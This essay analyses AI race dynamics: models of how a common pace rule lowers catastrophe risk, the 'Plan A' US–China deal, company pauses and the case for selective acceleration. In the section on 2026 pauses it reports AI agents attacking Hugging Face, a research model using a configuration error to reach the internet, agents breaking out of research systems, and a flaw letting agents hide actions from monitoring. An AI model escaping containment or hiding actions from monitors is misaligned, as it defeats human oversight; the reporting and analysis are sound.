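The assumption that a rival is close looks reasonable at present. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general capability index and was only three points behind on another. These scores don't cover models that either company has not released. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which also suggests a short lead.

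Leads could grow if developers became better at keeping their methods secret, or if the leader could buy far more chips. But in the worked example, the lead would have to grow from six months to four and a half years to cancel the effect of speeding everyone up by four years. A much larger lead in capability wouldn't necessarily be enough. Even if AI systems doing research took the leader as far in six months as human researchers would get in five years, a rival could still reach the same point six months later.

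If the leader used those AI researchers to do five years of safety work during its six-month lead, the risk at launch would fall to 3.9% on the accelerated schedule and 1.6% on the original one. AI labour makes both launches safer in this example, but the faster schedule is still about two and a half times as dangerous.

The argument is much weaker if the initial risk is low. If launching today carried a 1% risk instead of 50%, speeding up both developers by four years would add only about 0.13 percentage points to the launch risk but avoid about 0.4 points of background risk, at 0.1% a year, so sooner would be safer. The two effects balance when the initial risk is about 3%. People who disagree about acceleration may therefore agree about how races work but have different views of how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

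Developers might also stop out of self-interest, since a takeover would harm their owners and staff too. There is some evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back before anything has gone wrong, even with a rival close behind. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

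But under this argument, developers may need much longer than six weeks. In the worked example, a six-week delay lowers the risk from 11.1% to 10.8%. Anthropic may reduce the risk by more than that, because it has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety, security and compliance work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

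A longer voluntary delay would be harder for a company to accept. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely despite its leaders' warnings. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

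## How much faster rivals go than under a common rule

Companies that won't slow down alone might be willing to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference that could make over the last stretch of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories finish this stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that holds all three to the same slower pace, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

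### What a month of delay does

Each laboratory in the model divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Racing laboratories use 45% for customers, 50% for capability and 5% for safety. Total computing power doubles every six months however they divide it, so a laboratory that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each later level. Halving capability research therefore delays the end of the stretch by only about four months.

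Better models also speed up research, so at full speed the first half of Gan's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes only three. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those last three months.

Gan's two sources of danger, using capable systems and training stronger ones, combine with safety knowledge in one formula:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly hazard rate, F is capability and dF/dt is how fast it grows. The danger from use, h(F), continues during a pause, while the danger from training, k(F) × dF/dt, stops. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. If 5% of computing power goes to safety, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%.

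An extra month brings more safety knowledge but also more exposure, and Gan calls the net fall in cumulative hazard the value of a month. At the racing pace, the extra knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so the month is worth 0.083, allowing for rounding. It would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Delay has negative value when the extra exposure to danger outweighs the benefit of what people learn. If safety researchers made no progress at all, each extra month would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule would let the laboratories go at full speed. Delay is also worth less if the dangerous period is naturally short. When Gan spreads the same total danger over nine months instead of 18, a month's extra exposure reduces the value of delay by 0.064, offsetting more than half of the benefit from learning.

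### Why each laboratory turns the month down

If a catastrophe happens at any of the three laboratories, all of them lose everything. Otherwise each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. Finishing earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. With a one-year lead over two rivals who are tied, its chance is 55%, compared with a third if all three are tied.

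If one laboratory delays by a month while the others carry on, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by only a third of 8.3%, or about 2.75%. The laboratory loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because its profits come later, and about 2.5% because a rival is now more likely to win the prize. These losses cancel out the gain from the lower hazard, so the laboratory has no reason to slow down.

If all three delay by a month, the hazard falls by the full 8.3%. Nobody's chance of winning changes, so each gives up only 0.25%. They would gladly accept that month and many more after it. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a contest of strength κ, another month is worth accepting if its value V satisfies:

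- under a common rule, V ≥ r
- in a race, V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In Gan's example the first threshold is 0.25% and the second 8.3%. The table gives the results, including some halfway cases.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 months for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
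| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one laboratory limits itself, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. The other two slow down somewhat. Each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so a further month's lead adds proportionally less to its expected earnings.

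The contest matters so much because each laboratory also counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Removing the prize for speed cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each laboratory count all of that danger cuts it to 33%. Gan reports that the contest explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. A policy that weakened either incentive could therefore reduce the risk substantially.

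Publishing research could remove both incentives. If every laboratory released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also bring every laboratory to superintelligence sooner and increase everybody's danger in the same proportion, so each laboratory would have to weigh the whole danger against the whole gain. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the common-rule pace without being ordered to.

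This result requires complete and immediate publication. If laboratories publish after six months, each has a six-month head start on its own findings, and some of the racing returns. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. And the model fixes the number of laboratories at three, whereas published methods could let many more developers build dangerous systems.

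### Which numbers are assumptions

The model's 18 months and 75% are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain both speed and danger are. So the model can't be evidence that racing carries a 75% risk. It estimates how far a common rule would lower the risk if the assumptions were right.

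Gan also sets the strength of the contest by assumption rather than measurement, choosing the value at which racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability. If the contest were half as strong, they would devote about 8%, take 29 months and run a 49% risk. If customers switch easily between AI companies, coming first matters less and the race should be milder.

Even the figure for the productivity of safety research is based on a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that if outside assessors capped each company's risk, the chance of an AI takeover would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan instead uses 40% as the risk with a year-long pause at the start of the stretch, and works out how fast safety research would have to progress to produce it. But the common rule does well even if this guess is fairly inaccurate. If safety research is a quarter less productive than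 assumed, the risk is 7.4% under the common rule and 89% under racing. If it is twice as productive, the risks are 3.5% and 44%.

Gan repeats the exercise with a racing risk of 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%, and the stretch takes about 48 months by the paper's formula. A month of delay at the racing pace is worth only 1.7%, so there is less to gain from agreeing, but the 21-percentage-point reduction in risk is still large.

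The account of the race fails at the median risks of 5% to 10% found in surveys of AI researchers. When the racing risk is below about 12%, laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a contest, because they are impatient and each bears only part of the danger.

The model leaves out other dangers that build up during the delay, but adding them changes little. In the main case, the common rule takes 51 months longer than the race. Over that time, a background hazard of 0.1% a year would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. Even 1% a year would add about four points, while the rule cuts risk by 69.

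More seriously, the 6% leaves out the final transition, from AI that surpasses human scientists to superintelligence, which could be the most dangerous part. Gan assumes that the danger ends before this transition, perhaps because AI that surpasses human scientists, if still under control, could help align its successors. But in the AI Futures Project's default scenario, superintelligence follows only two months later, according to a passage quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide.

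The 69 months also depends on computing power doubling every six months for nearly six years, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold. Without that growth, a laboratory spending only 0.06% on capability would not finish. Gan also holds this share constant and assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. The AI Futures Project thinks late months are much more productive, because smarter AI systems could do more of the work. If so, a better rule would allow faster progress early on and save most of the delay for the end.

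### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project has also published a much larger plan, *AI 2040*, which describes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios for *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

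In the scenario, the two governments reach the deal in 2029. They trace existing chips through sales records, control the supply of new ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Both then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. They go further only once they are confident in the results.

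The plan calls for open research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, but keep conversations with customers private. Other countries could then spot dangerous practices, and nobody could build a large secret lead. Companies would not publish the finished models, because a hidden project could use one to start racing ahead and terrorists could strip out its safeguards.

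Delaying for much longer also has dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, says inspectors could probably find 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Treaties also tend to collapse, and better chips and methods could eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary university equipment.

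MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes halting all work that advances general AI capabilities until development can proceed safely, which could take decades. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long an agreement would last and whether stronger AI would help solve alignment safely. MIRI's halt makes more sense if the treaty would be stable, but if it is likely to fail after ten years, it would be better to use that time to develop and study stronger systems under supervision.

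Plan A would also build up an enormous overhang. If the deal broke down, both sides could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To prevent this, Plan A proposes putting new data centres where the rival could seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each owner would destroy its own before the rival could take them. This is clever, but both governments would have to leave some of their most valuable equipment exposed for years and trust that a crisis over it wouldn't start a war.

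Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds another reason the five-year pause would be hard to sustain. In the paper's example, China starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if America has stopped. By the end of the pause's second year, growth in computing power has cut the catch-up time to less than six months. America then has less time to notice and respond to cheating, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

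That happens after about 19 months in the example, far short of five years. If both sides also do verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend on invented values for what each country gains, so they don't rule out Plan A, but they suggest that its inspections would have to be very cheap and fast, or that computing power would have to grow more slowly during the pause.

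80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's creators see a 5% to 20% chance of something like it happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. Semafor reports criticism from people who reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, but someone can reject that idea and still support a slowdown. A substantial chance of disaster is reason enough if the delay would reduce it.

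Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The group thinks this kind of domestic rule could gain about a year before China caught up.

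A one-year delay is short compared with 69 months. In Gan's first model, the best common rule with a one-year limit on delay leaves a 47% risk, so most of the benefit depends on bringing in other countries. Some domestic rules can even increase the global risk if China keeps racing. In the companion paper, a monthly cap on risk and a ban on using the newest models for research both do this, although they make America safer. They slow America most near the end, when systems are very capable and China can catch up. Requiring minimum spending on customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly.

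### What companies and governments have agreed to

Long before these proposals, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping that promise would turn two competing laboratories into one project. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and in autumn 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, whose models were about equally capable.

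Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this from Gan's model, in which a lab gains much less by stopping alone than by stopping with the others.

Developers have since asked for rules that would bind everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators within the companies, coordination on the industry's pace, and global cooperation. OpenAI says in its blueprint for a federal framework that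 no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI.

These statements are weak evidence that companies want a common rule but won't slow down much alone, since a company can safely call for a limit it doesn't expect to face. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But letting in outside evaluators slows a company much less than accepting a limit on research.

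Governments have asked for little more so far. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

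Gan therefore doesn't expect it to slow the race, though the audits could make companies do more safety work. If all three laboratories raised their safety spending from 5% to 25%, the racing risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. On the paper's formulas, it would fall to about 46% if they kept capability research at 50% instead of raising it to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk is 4.1%.

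Gan's calculation probably overstates how much rivals speed up. It leaves out the revenue from customers that real companies need, so the laboratories can devote 25% of their computing power to safety, 75% to capability and none to customers. Even so, an agreement that doesn't limit speed gives up most of the available benefit. Companies might find it legally risky to agree on a speed limit among themselves, since competition law restricts what rivals can coordinate. A government could avoid much of that problem by imposing the limit itself.

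The US and China have also begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis. Plan A requires much more, including inspectors in each side's data centres and lists of its chips.

### Short pauses and long ones

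OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, even without a common rule. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a two-week break from training its latest models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

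The pause therefore achieved something, but it didn't show whether the company's controls were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had earlier that year found a separate flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

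These pauses show that competition doesn't make all restraint impossible. They are much weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay, since it could easily agree to a short pause that barely affects its position and still refuse a long one. In Gan's model, an 11-day pause lowers a laboratory's odds against each rival by less than 3%. A laboratory that slowed to the common-rule pace while its rivals carried on would have about a fortieth of each rival's odds.

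OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to giving up an advantage. It had to repair systems that its own models had broken out of, and another break-in could have driven away customers or brought stricter regulation. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and developers might not get a chance to stop and repair the damage if a superintelligence escaped.

Withholding a finished model is weaker evidence still. An opinion article in Persuasion notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September and had GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Both decisions to withhold a model may have protected the public and cost the companies revenue. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and can use the computing power that would have served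 customers to build the next one.

The pauses also came before the period that Gan models. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. If progress then speeds up as they expect, a company that paused for the same 11 days would miss out on more capability gains, and its rivals would have more to gain by continuing.

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next main training run until at least January is a somewhat better test, because no incident forced it. In Gan's model, a six-week delay would lower Anthropic's odds of beating each rival by about 10%. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it, with its own system ready to train and no accident to deal with.

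## Whether the more careful side should get there first

A developer that can't get its rivals to slow down might still lower the risk by reaching superintelligence first. This is the case for selective acceleration, which means speeding up one developer or country instead of the whole field. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better if that is someone who will take fewer risks and is less likely to abuse the power.

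Anthropic develops AI even though it considers the technology potentially very dangerous. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls this "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, since some safety methods work only on large ones. The company admitted that research on such models might speed up the release of dangerous technology. To limit that risk, it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities, and it kept the first version of Claude for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also said that if safety proved unsolvable, its role would be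 to warn others and help stop dangerous development.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 case is about countries. He claimed that "the free world's very survival" was at stake (quoted in Kannegieter, 2024), because superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He also wanted a lead for safety, because it "gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He thought America could "cash in" part of its lead to do more alignment work at the critical moment, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

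### What a better chance of winning is worth

Suppose the careful side's system would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and its rival's 30%. If the careful side has a 60% chance of being first, the expected risk is 60% of 20% plus 40% of 30%, or 24%.

Now suppose the careful side hurries and raises its chance of being first to 75%, but the faster race adds three percentage points to the risk whichever side wins. The expected risk is then 75% of 23% plus 25% of 33%, or 25.5%, which is higher than before even though the careful side is more likely to win.

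If a is the careful side's risk, b its rival's, and Δp the increase in the careful side's chance of winning, hurrying lowers the expected risk only if it adds less than this to both:

Δp × (b − a)

In the example, the break-even rise is 15% of ten points, or 1.5 points. Even making victory certain would justify a rise of only four points. The table changes one assumption at a time, but hurrying always adds three points to both risks.

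| Assumption | Risk without hurrying | Risk with hurrying | Break-even rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 25.5% | 1.5 points |
| Rival's risk is 50% | 32% | 30.5% | 4.5 points |
| Rival's risk is 22% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 0.3 points |
| Rival speeds up just as much, so the chance of winning stays at 60% | 24% | 27% | None |
| Methods leak, so the chance of winning reaches only 65% | 24% | 26.5% | 0.5 points |
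| Winner spends its lead on safety and cuts its own risk by four points | 24% | 22.5% | 4.5 points |

The last row shows Aschenbrenner's plan, which works in the example if the winner cuts its own risk by more than two points. But the leader would have to stop just before its system became extremely valuable, and it might have little time to do so. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial outline of his essay, Aschenbrenner expected vastly superhuman systems about a year after AI that could do any remote job.

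The same outline reports his view that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the finished model. The thief would gain years of capability research without necessarily adopting the owner's precautions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any project could prevent such a theft, since even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Strict security might also put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

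The careful side could also improve its chances by slowing its rival. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If limits on chip sales raised the careful side's chance of winning to 75% without making anyone rush, the risk in the example would fall to 22.5%. That is better than hurrying, although a rival that saw the limits as an attempt to defeat it might put more money into the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its own controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

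### Whether being first would be decisive

The example assumes that the first system settles the outcome. This is most plausible if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rivals, even together, could resist whoever has it. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage requires a jump in ability too fast for other countries to match, and a way around their nuclear deterrents. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might get around those deterrents by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

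The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, is sceptical. He argues that countermeasures could defeat such weapons, even ones designed by a superintelligence. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

If the sceptics are right, going first matters less, because the rival can still launch its own system afterwards. If either system could destroy humanity and their failures were independent, the total risk in the example would be 44% whoever went first. The careful side might still do some good by going first, since a well-aligned system could help make the second one safer, but the careful side couldn't count on stopping a reckless rival.

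If the sceptics are wrong, the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes racing more dangerous. An AI that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its makers. The sudden progress needed for such an advantage would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely a loss of control is, so someone who expects sudden progress and thinks alignment is easy could accept all this and still favour racing. Their argument is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to race because alignment is hard.

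### Sabotage and war

A country that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already constrains the great powers, and call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country would start by spying on a threatening project. It could then bribe insiders to corrupt the training data, or have hackers quietly make the finished model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

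Defending against all this would be difficult. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and wouldn't stop insiders or hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think countries may avoid openly rushing to build superintelligence, which would delay it without a treaty. To make the standoff less dangerous, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

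Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, they can keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, they don't know how close it is, or they think they can win. The first removes much of the reason to race, and the third means the race is dangerously close.

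Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and bombing a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research would be extraordinarily risky. In the early 1960s the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

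Even a small risk of war could outweigh the benefit of winning. If hurrying raised the careful side's chance of winning to 75% without making the systems more dangerous, it would lower the risk in the example from 24% to 22.5%. An added 2% chance of an existentially catastrophic war would cancel that reduction. A 10% chance of war between great powers would add that 2% if one such war in five permanently crippled civilisation.

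### What is good for a country

A race to superintelligence can benefit a country while harming humanity. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who think a superintelligence they built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. If these leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building it looks like the safer choice.

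Going ahead may not be the better choice for humanity. If America held back, and China had a 20% chance of building a superintelligence that in turn had a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of an escape would be 2%. If America went ahead, it would be 10%. Existential risk also includes permanent tyranny, but even if an American superintelligence could never lead to one, going ahead would lower the total risk only if a Chinese superintelligence that stayed under control had more than about a 44% chance of leading to permanent tyranny.

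Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that self-interest can favour restraint because, as in Carlsmith's game, each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They illustrate this with payoffs to each country of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing while its rival holds back, and 0 for holding back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2. If it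 were worth 8, the country would need to be 33% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when pausing serves a country's interests. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses is less likely to beat a rival that races, but causes no catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both countries.

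When the two countries are equally advanced and have a good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. In between, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so the countries are more willing to pause when a lead isn't decisive.

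By the same formulas, a careful country's lead lowers the risk if the alternative is a race, but it can also make an agreement to pause harder to reach. Suppose C is 2.5 and one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 5.7%. This is much lower than the 15% if both race, but higher than the zero risk if both pause, which would have been a stable outcome if neither had been ahead.

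The zero comes from the very optimistic assumption that a pause makes development completely safe. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, citing developments such as the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. But Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration, which wants "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for alignment.

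### When the winner is the danger

People who keep a superintelligence under control could still use it to seize power. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat every foreign army would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A dictator today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

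Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks AI companies like his own as the next danger after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the most advanced models and can influence enormous numbers of users.

Someone who favours a democratic lead can reply that it should be compared with a lead by the rival. A country with courts, elections and a free press starts with more protection against a coup than a dictatorship has against remaining one. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Working out whose orders are lawful, and who may change the rules, takes public debate and political oversight, which a hurried secret project makes difficult.

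So by racing, the careful side could lose some of what made it the better winner. In the original example, suppose hurrying doesn't make either system more likely to be misaligned, but secrecy makes a coup by the careful side's own leaders more likely. If the greater chance of a coup added more than two percentage points to the careful side's risk, hurrying would do more harm than good.

### Which side is the careful one

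Each side may believe that its own risk is 20% and its rival's 30%. If both hurry as a result, neither gains an advantage. If each side's hurrying adds three percentage points to both risks, the expected risk in the example rises from 24% to 30%.

Care is also both technical and political. A government might keep its AI under control and then use it to rule forever. If the risk of misalignment were five percentage points lower with China first than with America first, but the risk of permanent tyranny were fifteen points higher, America getting there first would still be ten points safer overall. Someone who thought the risk of tyranny was only five points higher would have no reason to prefer either side.

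China might not be racing America to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign of it in China's public statements or behaviour, and they cite research that attributes most of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence that China is racing, though one company's plan isn't necessarily its government's. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes a dangerous contest more likely.

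A side that really is more careful can also share what it knows about safety. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with solutions to alignment. If shared research cut the rival's risk from 30% to 26%, the total risk in the example would fall by 1.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.5 points gained by raising the careful side's chance of winning to 75% without any added danger. The rival might respond by launching sooner, which could reduce the gain. But sharing safety research works even if the side that shares it is wrong about being the more careful one.

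### What restraint gives away

Holding back can also raise the risk. If the careful side slows down alone and its chance of winning falls from 60% to 45%, the expected risk rises by 1.5 points to 25.5%, assuming each side's own risk stays the same. To offset that, the slower pace would have to lower both sides' risks by at least 1.5 points. So the fear of losing ground to an authoritarian state is a good objection to slowing down alone when it does little for safety. Amodei says AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and he considers China the country most likely to overtake America in AI.

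A common rule avoids this problem if every side obeys it, but someone has to enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that opponents of all restrictions on AI say chip export controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that an American moratorium would "empower bureaucracies" as well as help China. The danger of concentrated power is real, especially if the enforcer can keep building what it forbids others to build. The enforcer would then be the only side still advancing, even though nobody had chosen it for being careful.

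As long as superintelligence needs enormous data centres, inspectors can enforce a rule against building it by watching those and leaving nearly everyone else alone. If better methods eventually make it possible to build on ordinary hardware, enforcement could mean watching almost everyone, so a rule that is fairly harmless for five years might require a police state after thirty.

Enforcing a rule could still be worth the risk that its enforcer becomes a permanent tyranny. If the rule cut the expected risk from 24% to 15%, it would make humanity safer as long as the chance of such a tyranny was below about 11%. Countries could lower that chance by inspecting each other and applying the same limits to government projects. Deterrence by sabotage needs no central enforcer, but it would let any country with good enough hackers stop a project, even one safer than its own.

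## Whose interests set the best date

The date with the lowest existential risk may be a bad one for people alive today. In the earlier example of a 20% launch risk that halves every ten years, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the safest launch date is about 38 years away. Most of today's middle-aged and old people would be dead by then. Someone who cares only about people alive now could accept these numbers and still prefer to launch today, at a 20% risk instead of 5.1%.

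This person takes the person-affecting view, under which the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it would kill, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. On the impersonal view, possible future generations also count, and their lives make up most of what would be lost.

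### Years of delay and points of risk

Bostrom set out the impersonal case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Advanced technology could eventually let enormous numbers of people live good lives across many galaxies, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of those lives. But an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of them, while a delay would take away only a small part of a future that could last billions of years. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

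A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. If humanity's future would last a billion years, all equally good, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains the same amount. If the future would last only ten thousand years, lowering the risk by one point still makes up for a century of delay. As long as waiting does make humanity safer, this trade-off favours speed only for someone who expects a short future even if the launch goes well.

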